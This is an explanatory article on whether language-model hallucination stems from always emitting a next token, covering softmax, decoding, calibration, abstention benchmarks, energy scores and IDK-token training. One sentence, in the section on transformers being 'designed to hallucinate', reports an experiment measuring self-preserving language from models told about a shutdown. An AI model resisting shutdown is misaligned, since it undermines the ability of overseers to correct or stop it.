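# Hallucination as a consequence of always emitting a next token

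## How a language model produces text, and what "cannot abstain" might mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT build their replies by running that computation repeatedly. The replies are nearly always fluent but sometimes false, and researchers call the plausible falsehoods hallucinations. One common explanation is that the network returns a next piece of text for any input, so it cannot abstain when it can't answer a question and has to make something up. The usual reply is that "I don't know" is also text, and that a model's training determines whether the model produces it.

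### From input to next token

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are units of text, often a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of items or more. For every token in the vocabulary, the network's last layer computes a raw score, the logit. A function named softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller (2026), in *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI*, give it in a form equivalent to this:

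$$P_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. The exponential of any number is positive, so every token gets some probability, and the division makes the probabilities sum to one. A high temperature flattens the distribution, and a low one concentrates it on the tokens with the highest logits.

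A decoding procedure turns the model's probabilities into text. It picks one token, appends it to the input, and runs the network again on the longer input, which is why such models are called autoregressive. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after discarding unlikely tokens. The loop ends when the procedure picks the end-of-sequence token, a vocabulary item used only to stop generation, or when the output reaches a length limit.

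In this example, a model receives the prompt "What is Ada Quill's birthday?" and has only five tokens to choose from. Ada Quill and all the numbers are invented.

| Candidate first token | Logit | Probability at $T=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| March | 2.0 | 0.44 |
| I | 1.6 | 0.29 |
| June | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| She | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| end-of-sequence | −2.0 | 0.01 |

Greedy decoding picks "March". The network now runs on the prompt plus "March" and returns a new distribution, say 0.35 for "12", 0.30 for "3", 0.25 for "21" and 0.10 for everything else. Greedy decoding picks "12", so the output gives the birthday as March 12. Sampling would have picked "I" at the first step in about 29 runs out of 100. After "I", suppose the network gives 0.85 to "don't" and 0.10 to "believe". Most of those runs would then begin "I don't" and could continue to "I don't know".

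The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its steps. "March 12" has probability 0.44 × 0.35, or about 0.15, and "I don't" has probability 0.29 × 0.85, or about 0.25. "I don't" is the most likely two-token opening in this example, but greedy decoding misses it because it picks the most likely single token at the first step, which is "March". The decoding rule, as well as the network, can therefore determine whether a reader gets a date or an admission of ignorance.

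Changing the decoding rule alone is unlikely to help much, though. Fingscheidt and colleagues asked a small Llama 3 model, with three billion parameters, which river flows through the German city of Braunschweig. The correct answer is the Oker. When they let the sampler draw from many tokens, the model answered "Ocker", which is not the name of any river. When they allowed only tokens with a probability of at least 6%, it answered the Oste. With a 15% minimum, it answered the Oder, then contradicted itself in the same sentence. They report only one output per setting, so this evidence is anecdotal, but neither of the stricter settings produced the right river or an "I don't know".

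### Where the probabilities come from

In pretraining, developers adjust the network's parameters so that it predicts the next token across a huge body of text. The quantity they minimise is the cross-entropy: at each position, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. If a training text had continued the prompt above with "March", the loss there would be −ln 0.44, about 0.82. With "June" it would be about 1.83. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, write the same objective for whole texts:

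$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat{p}(x)\right]$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat{p}$ is the model's. Truth appears nowhere in the formula. As the company's web article on the paper, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), points out, the training text carries no labels that mark statements as true or false. Nor does the formula penalise admissions of ignorance as such. Where people write "I don't know", a model lowers its loss by giving those words the probability they have in the text. If they seldom write it after a certain kind of question, the model has little reason to make it likely there.

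Pretraining produces a base model, and post-training then shapes how it responds, using example replies, rewards, or both. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) stresses that training on example replies uses the same next-token objective as pretraining; only the text differs. Training by reward raises the probability of outputs that score well, so the score for "I don't know" matters a great deal. Kalai and colleagues find that most popular tests give that answer no credit.

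### Hallucination, abstention and the inputs that call for it

Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. Other researchers use the word for any claim that the supplied evidence does not support, even a true one, so hallucination rates measured under the two definitions are not comparable. A model can also hallucinate when it has the information it needs, so not every hallucination is a failure to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it returned 2 or 3, although the prompt contained everything needed for the right answer, 1.

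*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. It treats abstention as a spectrum, from a flat "I don't know" to replies that decline and then offer a tentative answer. The definition also includes refusals of harmful requests, which are a separate matter because a model may have every fact needed for a dangerous recipe, while hallucination concerns replies where the knowledge or the information is missing. The opposite mistake, false abstention, is declining a question that the model could have answered correctly.

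Calibration is agreement between probabilities and observed frequencies. Kalai and colleagues compare it to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. A model can be well calibrated and never abstain. Suppose it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability of being a stranger's birthday. That is a perfectly calibrated statement of ignorance. Sampling from it nonetheless produces one definite date, wrong 364 times out of 365, and nothing in the printed date shows how flat the distribution was. (Kalai and colleagues build a lower bound on the error rates of base models from cases like this.)

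An out-of-distribution input differs substantially from the training data, though it may make perfect sense. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. This question may be rare in training text, and some models may get it wrong for that reason. OpenAI's article gives the example of a question in Māori put to a small model that has learned no Māori.

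People who say that a model "should have abstained" may have different kinds of input in mind. A string of random characters is incoherent and contains no question, so no answer could be right or wrong, and the sensible reply is to ask what the user meant. "Who was Einstein's third wife?" is clear but rests on a false premise, since he married twice, and a good reply corrects it. Other unanswerable questions lack a detail that the user could supply, or ask for something nobody has found out. A question about a living researcher's birthday, by contrast, has a definite answer that other people can give. If the model never learned the date, the fault is in its knowledge rather than in the question, and it should output "I don't know" or, if it has a search tool, look the date up.

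Wen and colleagues separate the last case from the unanswerable ones in the same way, by whether the problem lies in the query or in the model's knowledge. The distinction matters when interpreting benchmarks, several of which ask about invented concepts because inventing something is far easier than establishing which real facts a model has failed to learn. *PhantomBench* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether a model's behaviour on invented concepts indicates how it handles rare but real ones.

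### Three meanings of "cannot abstain"

Taken literally, the claim is that the model must emit some token. This is true of the ordinary decoding loop, because the probabilities over the vocabulary sum to one and the procedure always picks a token. But the first token can be the end-of-sequence token, which leaves the reply empty. *The Silence of the LLaMbs*, a small personal experiment, measured the probability that a chat model would end its turn immediately for 60 prompts. The prompt "Your response should be empty" got 0.58%, and it was one of only six prompts that the write-up lists as exceptions. When the experimenter added 50 to the end marker's logit, the reply was empty, so the architecture allowed empty replies but the learned probabilities made them rare. Engineers can also add other ways to abstain. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adds a special abstention token to the vocabulary,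 which halts generation when the model selects it, and *LEMON* (2026) describes a separate function that checks each new token and can withhold it.

A language model must always emit a next token, but it doesn't have to make a substantive assertion about whatever the user asked, because it can use ordinary tokens to say "I don't know." The need to emit a token is often taken to mean that the model must make such an assertion, which would follow only if every string it can produce made one. Kalai and colleagues mention a degenerate model that outputs "I don't know" to everything. It could run on the same softmax and the same loop as any chatbot, and it would never state a falsehood about anyone's birthday, though it would be useless.

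Working models also produce such strings. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) collected the first tokens with which ten models opened a deferral and, after human annotators checked them in context, arrived at a set of 17, including "I", "Sorry", "Cannot" and "Unanswerable". On average, the first token correctly indicated whether the full reply was a deferral 97.6% of the time. In most of the exceptions, the model began with a substantive token and deferred later. The first token is not conclusive, however, because "I" can also open an answer such as "I believe it was March".

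*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) directly tested whether models can abstain by giving three older OpenAI models 100 questions with no supporting text and an instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100, and GPT-3.5-turbo on 62. These results show that models with an ordinary output layer can abstain on request, though GPT-3.5-turbo did so unreliably. Without the instruction, the recorded abstention rate was zero for all three models. That figure is somewhat suspect because the scoring counted only outputs that began with the word "ABSTAIN", so an uninstructed "I'm not sure" was recorded as a hallucination, as was a correct answer from memory.

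The inference from "must emit a token" to "must assert something" is somewhat stronger when the output format leaves no way to abstain. If software accepts only a date in a required field, or a multiple-choice test has no "unknown" option, every permitted output is an answer. *PhantomFill* (2026) is about this situation, in which a form requires an answer and models invent one. But the inability to abstain there comes from the form's design, not from the softmax.

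The remaining claim is that a model has no dependable way to abstain when it should. Testing it requires measuring how likely the model is to produce an abstention in those cases, which the formula for the output layer cannot tell us. The best-known illustration comes from Kalai and colleagues, who in May 2025 asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, in day-and-month form, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn. The prompt allowed the model to decline, so the format did not force a guess. The differing dates also suggest that the model spread its probability over many dates without strongly favouring any, and that this spread did not lead to an admission of ignorance. The example is one question to one model that is now well over a year old, so it does not show how often models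 fail to abstain.

Abstention rates vary widely between models that all generate text token by token. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported in 2025 that its o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 24% and 22%. If the need to emit a token forced the errors, the second model probably could not have avoided so many of them. Abstention also depends on the kind of question. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tested leading models of its time on 20 datasets, found near-perfect abstention on one set of known unknowns and almost none on MediQ, a medical set.

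To be dependable, a model has to abstain on the right questions. A high abstention rate is not enough, since a model that always outputs "I don't know" has the highest rate possible. In a smaller test, Hintsanen's instruction also made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini decline one in ten questions whose answer was in the supplied text. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding "Unknown" as a third option to true-or-false questions seriously reduced accuracy on problems the models were able to solve, and that using an unrelated random word instead had a similar effect. Some apparent abstention may therefore be a response to the layout of the question, with little connection to whether the model could have answered it.

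## Why the output layer has no built-in option for "no answer"

The architectural argument depends on two properties of softmax. Its outputs always sum to one, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them.

Because the output probabilities sum to one, decoding always has a token to pick, even when the distribution is flat, as in the example of the 365 equally likely birthdays.

The second property is easier to see in numbers. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Now add 10 to every logit. Each exponential grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and so does their sum, so the factor cancels:

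$$\frac{e^{z_i+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{z_i}}{e^{c}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 12, 11 and 10 therefore give the same three probabilities, and so do −5, −6 and −7.

This matters if logits measure something like evidence. High logits for all three tokens might mean there is strong evidence for each, and low logits might mean there is little for any, but softmax preserves only the differences. A classifier with a separate yes-or-no output for each option usually applies the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$ to each logit. This turns −5, −6 and −7 into 0.007, 0.002 and 0.001, which amounts to rejecting all three. Softmax can't reject every option unless one of them is "none of these".

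### What an energy score keeps

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the overall level of the logits to spot unfamiliar inputs. Their energy score is the logarithm of the softmax denominator, with the sign reversed:

$$E(x) = -T\,\log \sum_i e^{z_i/T}$$

At $T=1$, the logits 2, 1 and 0 have an energy of −2.41. Adding 10 to each logit lowers the energy to −12.41, while subtracting 7 from each raises it to +4.59. Softmax gives the same probabilities in all three cases, so the energy captures a difference that the probabilities don't. Liu and colleagues treat low energy as a sign that an input resembles the training data.

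They worked with image classifiers. In their illustration, a network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes gave its top class a probability of 1.0 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, which fit none of the classes. The energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. They then set the detector to accept 95% of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. Averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images, it accepted 51% using the top softmax probability and 33% using energy. On a measure that doesn't depend on one cut-off, the average gain from using energy was only about one percentage point, and energy did worse on two of the six collections, including the house numbers.

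Liu and colleagues argue that energy should track familiarity, because training lowers the energy of the correct label on the training data. But the training loss does not depend on the level of the logits either. For a correct token $y$ the loss is $-z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and adding a constant to every logit changes the two terms by equal and opposite amounts. If the first token in the example is the correct one, the gradients on the three logits are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. These sum to zero, so training pushes the logits apart without directly pushing them all up or down.

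We can also change the energies without changing the model's behaviour. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, writes the last layer of a language model as $z = Wh + b$, where $h$ is the network's internal state at the current position and each row of $W$ belongs to one token. Adding the same vector $u$ to every row of $W$ shifts every logit by the same amount, $u \cdot h$, so the probabilities and the generated text stay the same. (This assumes that the model doesn't also use $W$ to encode its input tokens, as some models do.) But $h$ differs from one input to the next, so the energies of different inputs shift by different amounts, and some choices of $u$ could reverse their order. The training loss alone therefore doesn't guarantee that energy tracks familiarity, and someone has to check this for each network.

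Liu and colleagues also propose adding a term to the loss that penalises high energy on familiar images and low energy on unfamiliar ones. This cut the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted as familiar to 3.3%, but it required a large collection of unfamiliar images to train on.

Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *HIDE and Seek* (2025) defines the same score over a model's vocabulary and uses it as a baseline for detecting hallucinations. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) ranks scientific hypotheses by raw logits, on the grounds that normalising over the whole vocabulary can distort the confidence signal.

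*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly. It sampled several answers to each question from two language models, averaged the negative logits of the chosen tokens, and compared this with semantic entropy, a score of how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. The logits were better at separating right answers from wrong ones by about 3 to 6 percentage points, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The gap was larger when all the sampled answers meant the same thing. Semantic entropy is zero for all such questions, so it scored 50%, while the logits scored between 59% and 67%. That is a real but modest signal, and the comparison doesn't show that it comes from the information softmax discards. When the answers agree, semantic entropy ignores the token probabilities too, so ordinary probabilities might have done as well as logits.

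A familiar input can also have an answer the network never learned. "What is Ada Quill's birthday?" is a very common kind of question, so a network could reasonably give it a low energy even if the date never appeared in its training data.

Some researchers would drop the normalisation over tokens. *Why Energy-Based Models?*, a draft blog post (Miranda, 2026), describes models that give each whole sequence a single score, without requiring the scores to add up to a fixed total. Such a model could give every candidate answer a bad score. Turning the scores into probabilities would require a sum over every possible sequence, which has $V^n$ terms for $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$, far too many to compute. Autoregressive models avoid this sum by normalising over one token position at a time. Someone would also still have to decide how bad a score must be before a system using whole-sequence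 scores withholds an answer.

### The claim that transformers are designed to hallucinate

The broadest version of the argument concerns the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, write that the model "has no option to suspend, defer, or abstain; it must continue." They take their account of why the continuation goes wrong from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. On this account, people understand things from within a world where events happen in order and some things matter to them. A transformer relates tokens only to other tokens, so its space of meanings is "flat", and when a prompt requires grounding in a world, the model produces fluent fiction.

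Their example is a prompt about how Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle, who lived some nineteen centuries earlier. They expect a model to answer as if the premise were true, because the two names occur in similar contexts. They concede that current leading models are less likely to make this mistake, and that a model that does make it can often give both men's dates when asked directly. They attribute the improvement to "scaffolding" such as reinforcement learning and retrieval, which they think masks the problem.

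*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) disputes the account of Kalai and colleagues, who blame hallucination partly on tests that reward guessing. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue in the paper that calling an output a guess assumes the model could have done something else. In their view it couldn't, because it simply computes the next token, so rewards can change the style of its output but can't stop it from generating.

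Some of this follows from the architecture, since the standard loop emits a token at every step. But the model can still abstain in words. Ackermann and Emanuilov partly grant this in the second paper, where they describe abstention as "just another token sequence" that appears when the context triggers a learned pattern. That is accurate, but it is equally true of "Paris" after "The capital of France is". If being a learned pattern disqualified an abstention, it would also disqualify every correct answer. The important question is whether the contexts that trigger "I don't know" are the ones in which the model would otherwise be wrong.

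Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that a transformer can say "I don't know" at the right times only by luck, because nothing inside it corresponds to not knowing. They say a low probability shows only a lack of statistical precedent. This is a claim about what the hidden layers compute, so the form of the output layer can't settle it. Softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, but it acts only at the last step. If earlier layers compute anything that correlates with ignorance, they can use it to raise the logit of "I" above that of "March", and softmax preserves that difference. Even if low probability shows only a lack of precedent, a model that learned its facts from text will often lack precedent where it lacks knowledge, so abstaining whenever precedent was thin would avoid many errors.

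The rest of the argument is philosophical. Even if a transformer has no access to a world, holds no beliefs and doesn't understand ignorance as people do, we can't infer from this how often it will output a false birthday. We can judge a transformer by its outputs, just as we judge a smoke alarm by whether it goes off when there is a fire, even though it has no concept of fire.

The first paper also weakens the case against incentives. It lists four mechanisms that push models towards fluent answers, including fine-tuning that rewards complete replies and penalises refusals, which is very close to the explanation the second paper rejects. For future work, it suggests training that rewards withholding and deferring, which would make little sense if rewards couldn't affect whether a model abstains.

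The evidence isn't strong either. The first paper presents seven GPT-4 outputs, one per prompt, and doesn't measure how often such failures occur. In one, the model credits Marie Curie with discovering nuclear fission in 1950, which is a hallucination. In others, it continues a story oddly. For example, a man puts on his coat, picks up a vacuum cleaner and goes to the opera. It's hard to see what would count as a false statement in such a story. An experiment on twelve models measured how often they produced self-preserving language when told about a shutdown, which has little to do with factual error.

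The second paper relies on an external gate that checks each answer against a store of facts about rivers and philosophers and blocks whatever it can't confirm. No false answer got through, which is a good reason to use a gate where such a store exists, but this doesn't show that a model without a gate can't learn to abstain. The paper also reports that false answers persisted when prompts or fine-tuning offered the model a way to abstain, but a method that leaves some errors may still remove many.

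### When the most probable output is nothing

The vocabulary already includes a way to stop, the end-of-sequence token, and in one sense models give it a surprising amount of weight. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, studied networks that translate English into German. These systems normally use beam search, which keeps a handful of the most probable partial translations at each step and can miss the most probable complete one. Stahlberg and Byrne built a search that always finds it. Adding tokens never makes a text more probable, so their search could safely drop any partial translation already less probable than a complete one it had found.

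For 51.8% of the 2,169 test sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the end-of-sequence token. Greedy decoding and beam search never produced an empty translation, and they gave reasonable results only because they failed to find the most probable translation. Using an exact search, which does find it, lowered a standard score for similarity to human translations from 30.3 to 2.1. With a larger and better model, the empty translation was still the most probable for about a quarter of the sentences.

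An empty translation can be more probable than a good one because a translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) gives an example in which the tokens of a good 20-token translation have an average log-probability of −0.40, or a probability of about 0.67 each. The whole translation then has a log-probability of −8.0, just above the −8.94 of the empty one. If the average drops to −0.45, the total falls to −9.0 and the empty translation becomes more probable, although its probability is only about 0.00013. Label smoothing, a common training technique that shifts a little of the target probability from the correct token to all the others, lowers the average by about 0.05.

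Language models large enough for chat show the same pattern. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) ran an exact search on LLaMA-7B, a base model, and found that the empty reply was the most probable for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained further on full replies to users, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. All three models have the same kind of output layer, so the large difference probably comes from what they learned.

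Yoshida and colleagues found that most prompts whose best reply was not empty asked for a fact with a single answer, while empty replies tended to go with open-ended requests. When a request has a huge number of good answers, each gets a tiny probability, so one short, generic output can be more probable than any of them. The empty replies therefore aren't evidence that these models stop when they lack knowledge.

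They show that this could happen even in a perfectly trained model. Suppose a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, and a small share of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. Once that share exceeds about $8 \times 10^{-30}$, each bad output is more probable than any single good abstract, though sampling from the model would still almost never produce a bad one. The empty string may therefore rank high because there are many ways to answer well, regardless of whether the model can answer correctly.

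Softmax helps keep the empty reply available because it never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) reports that the empty string scored higher than the beam search translation much less often when the output function could set some probabilities to zero. Such functions can rule out stopping at a given step, which softmax cannot do, but their probabilities still sum to one, so the loop still has to pick a token.

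### A token for "I don't know"

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added the missing option directly. They put a new token, IDK, into the vocabulary of existing models and continued training them on ordinary text with a modified loss. No one had to label which facts a model knew. Whenever the model's top prediction differs from the token that really comes next, called the gold token, the loss moves part of the target to IDK:

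$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\lambda)\log p(\text{gold}) - \lambda \log p(\text{IDK})$$

$$\lambda = \Pi\left(1 - \frac{p(\text{gold})}{\max_i p(i)}\right)$$

The constant $\Pi$ caps the share of the target probability that IDK can receive, and Cohen and colleagues set it to one half. Suppose the training text gives June as the month of Ada Quill's birthday, and the model gives "June" a probability of 0.16 and "March" 0.44. Then $\lambda$ is about 0.32, so the target is 0.68 for "June" and 0.32 for IDK. If the text had given March, the model's top prediction would have been right and $\lambda$ would have been zero. The loss would then be the ordinary one plus $-\log(1-p(\text{IDK}))$, a penalty for putting probability on IDK when it isn't needed. The ratio in $\lambda$ depends only on the difference between two logits, so the method uses only information that softmax keeps.

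IDK can become the model's most probable token, even though the gold token always keeps at least half the target, because IDK's share adds up across similar questions. Suppose the training data has many questions about strangers' birthdays, and on each one the model gives one date 2% and spreads the rest evenly over the other 364. On nearly all of them, $\lambda$ comes to about 0.43. The correct date changes from one question to the next, so each date receives less than 0.2% of the target on average, while IDK receives about 43% almost every time. The model can then lower its loss by making IDK its most probable token.

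$\lambda$, which Cohen and colleagues call an uncertainty factor, measures how far the correct token's probability falls below the highest probability. If the model gave all 365 dates exactly the same probability, the correct one would tie for the highest, so $\lambda$ would be zero and training would lower the probability of IDK despite the model's uncertainty.

Their largest experiment further trained Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model with seven billion parameters, on about a billion tokens. They tested it on completing factual statements without any supporting text. In the table, precision is the share of attempted answers that are correct, and "correct after" is the share of all questions answered correctly, which they call recall. The last two columns are calculated from those figures. All values are percentages.

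| Test | Correct before | Precision after | Correct after | Wrong after | IDK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1 | 71.1 | 40.6 | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2 | 88.5 | 65.5 | 8.5 | 26.0 |
| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8 | 72.0 | 44.3 | 17.2 | 38.5 |
| TriviaQA | 52.0 | 72.5 | 52.0 | 19.7 | 28.3 |
| PopQA | 35.5 | 78.1 | 20.5 | 5.7 | 73.8 |

On TriviaQA, wrong answers fell from 48% of questions to about 20%, and the share of correct ones didn't change. On PopQA, wrong answers fell from 64.5% to about 6%, but the model also lost more than two fifths of its correct answers. Cohen and colleagues describe the loss of knowledge as small, which is fair for three or four of the tests but hard to defend for PopQA. When they trained the same model on the same text with the ordinary loss function, its scores barely moved, so new facts in the training text don't explain the gains.

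The method is also fragile. Without the cap and the penalty, training collapsed and the model put most of its probability on IDK everywhere. Even with both safeguards, training went wrong in the two smallest models tested, which had 70 and 160 million parameters. The new token's initial probability was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss enormous. At the worst point, none of the 160-million-parameter model's predictions were correct.

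In the same experiments, Cohen and colleagues also tested the original Mistral model, which has no IDK token. They counted an answer as an abstention when the probability of its first token fell below a threshold tuned on separate data. On TriviaQA this raised precision from 52.0% to 70.4%, though recall fell to 41.1%. On PopQA precision rose to 64.6% with a recall of 20.6%, almost the same as after the special training. The IDK token did better overall, but the unmodified model's softmax probabilities already contained a good deal of information about which answers were likely to be wrong. If normalisation had destroyed that information, a threshold on those probabilities couldn't have recovered it.

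A reject symbol therefore solves only part of the problem. It gives the model one token for the probability it would otherwise divide among "I", "Sorry" and "Unknown", and it makes abstentions easy for software to detect. But it is one more token in the same softmax, and it does nothing until the model has learned in training when to give it a high logit. Someone also has to choose how readily the model uses it. When Cohen and colleagues raised $\Pi$, the model used IDK more often where the original model had been wrong, but also somewhat more often where it had been right.

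Cohen and colleagues' training signal also can't fully distinguish ignorance from freedom of choice, because it pushes the model toward IDK after every failed prediction in ordinary text, even where many different words would have been equally good. They acknowledge this and suggest restricting the loss to tokens such as names. The effect was noticeable enough that, when they tested the model on writing summaries, they made the decoder ignore the IDK token because it was so likely to appear somewhere in a longer text.

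## What models do with unfamiliar, meaningless or empty input

Researchers have found, mostly in image classifiers, that strange input can produce softmax probabilities that are nearly equal or concentrated on a single option. If strange input always produced nearly equal probabilities, software could detect this and withhold the answer. But if a network gave one option 99% for an image of static, a threshold on the probabilities would let the answer through.

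### High confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of classifiers assigns nearly 100% probability to one class when an input looks nothing like the training data. These classifiers are neural networks that use the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Their other operations are linear or simple pooling.

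Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the logit of class $k$ is a linear function of the input plus a constant, $f_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$. Now take an image $x$, written as a list of pixel values, and multiply every value by a growing number $\alpha$. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, $\alpha x$ eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead of the others by an amount that grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so the probability of that class tends to one:

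$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

Suppose there are two classes, with $v_k \cdot x$ equal to 0.3 and 0.1 and no constant terms. The gap between the logits is $0.2\alpha$, so the first class has a probability of 0.55 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.88 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 50$.

The proof covers almost every starting image. It requires that inputs can grow without limit and that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider almost certain in a normally trained network. A higher temperature doesn't prevent the effect, because it divides the gap between class scores by a fixed number while the gap keeps growing.

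This overconfidence depends on the layers before the softmax, not on the softmax alone. Hein and colleagues also studied radial basis function networks, an older design whose units respond only to inputs near stored training examples. Far from all of those examples, every logit approaches zero, and the same softmax gives nearly equal probabilities.

Pixel values in real images have an upper limit, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them. Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on valid images. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in three ways: normally, with added noise images for which the correct output was 10% for every class, and with noise images altered to make the network as confident as possible. The table gives the average probability of the top class.

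| Input | Normal training | Noise added | Altered noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the ten classes | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100, a related set | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

The normal classifier was less confident on noise than on familiar photographs, but its average confidence on noise was still 0.825, far above the 0.1 of a uniform guess. Training on noise lowered that average to 0.1 and also lowered confidence on house numbers, with almost no effect on accuracy. It made no difference for CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training data. A network can therefore learn to give low confidence to noise but not to an unfamiliar kind of object.

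The third method delayed the effect in the theorem but did not prevent it. Hein and colleagues multiplied random images by larger and larger numbers until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 8.1 after normal training and 45.3 after training on altered noise.

### Why the theorem doesn't cover language models

A language model's input can't be scaled up without limit, because the model looks up a learned vector for each token. A user can type random characters but can't multiply a token's vector by 50. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length, the number of possible inputs is also finite.

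Transformers also aren't linear within regions. Attention, the step that combines information from different tokens, multiplies quantities computed from the input together and applies its own softmax. Most transformers also normalise their internal vectors. One common method, layer normalisation, subtracts a vector's average from each entry and divides by the standard deviation. It turns both (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) into about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), removing the tenfold difference in size. If a model normalises its last internal vector before computing the logits, the gaps between the logits can't exceed a fixed maximum.

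That maximum may still be large enough to give one token a probability of 0.999. Language models may therefore be overconfident on strange inputs, but this theorem can't prove it.

### When predictions fall back to a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks often become less confident as their inputs become stranger. They compared each network's output with the best constant prediction, meaning the single output that gives the lowest average training loss when the network ignores the input:

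$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label of training example $i$. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the best constant output is the frequency of each label. If 60% of the reviews in a training set are positive, that output gives every review a 60% probability of being positive.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with several kinds of network. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple model to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's predictions generally came to the best constant. Most of the data were images, but one dataset was text, made up of Amazon reviews, which they gave to DistilBERT, a small transformer that classifies text. They found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are inputs deliberately altered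 to mislead a network.

Kang and colleagues traced the effect in small image networks. The internal vectors for familiar images pointed mostly in directions that the later layers' weights responded to. The vectors for unfamiliar images aligned less with those directions, so the signal from the input shrank as it passed through the later layers. The output then depended mainly on the biases, which are constants that a layer adds regardless of the input. When they set the vector at a late layer to zero, which removed all signal from the input, the output closely matched the best constant.

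This is consistent with Hein and colleagues' result, because multiplying an image by a large number strengthens its signal, while rotating an image or adding noise to it often weakens the signal inside the network. Both papers' findings also allow for a lot of overconfidence, since predictions can move towards the best constant and still be far from it.

If a network falls back to a constant output on unfamiliar input, the choice of loss can make that output an abstention. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action, which was 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same label earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. A network that falls back to these averages predicts −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so a system that picks the highest predicted reward will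 abstain.

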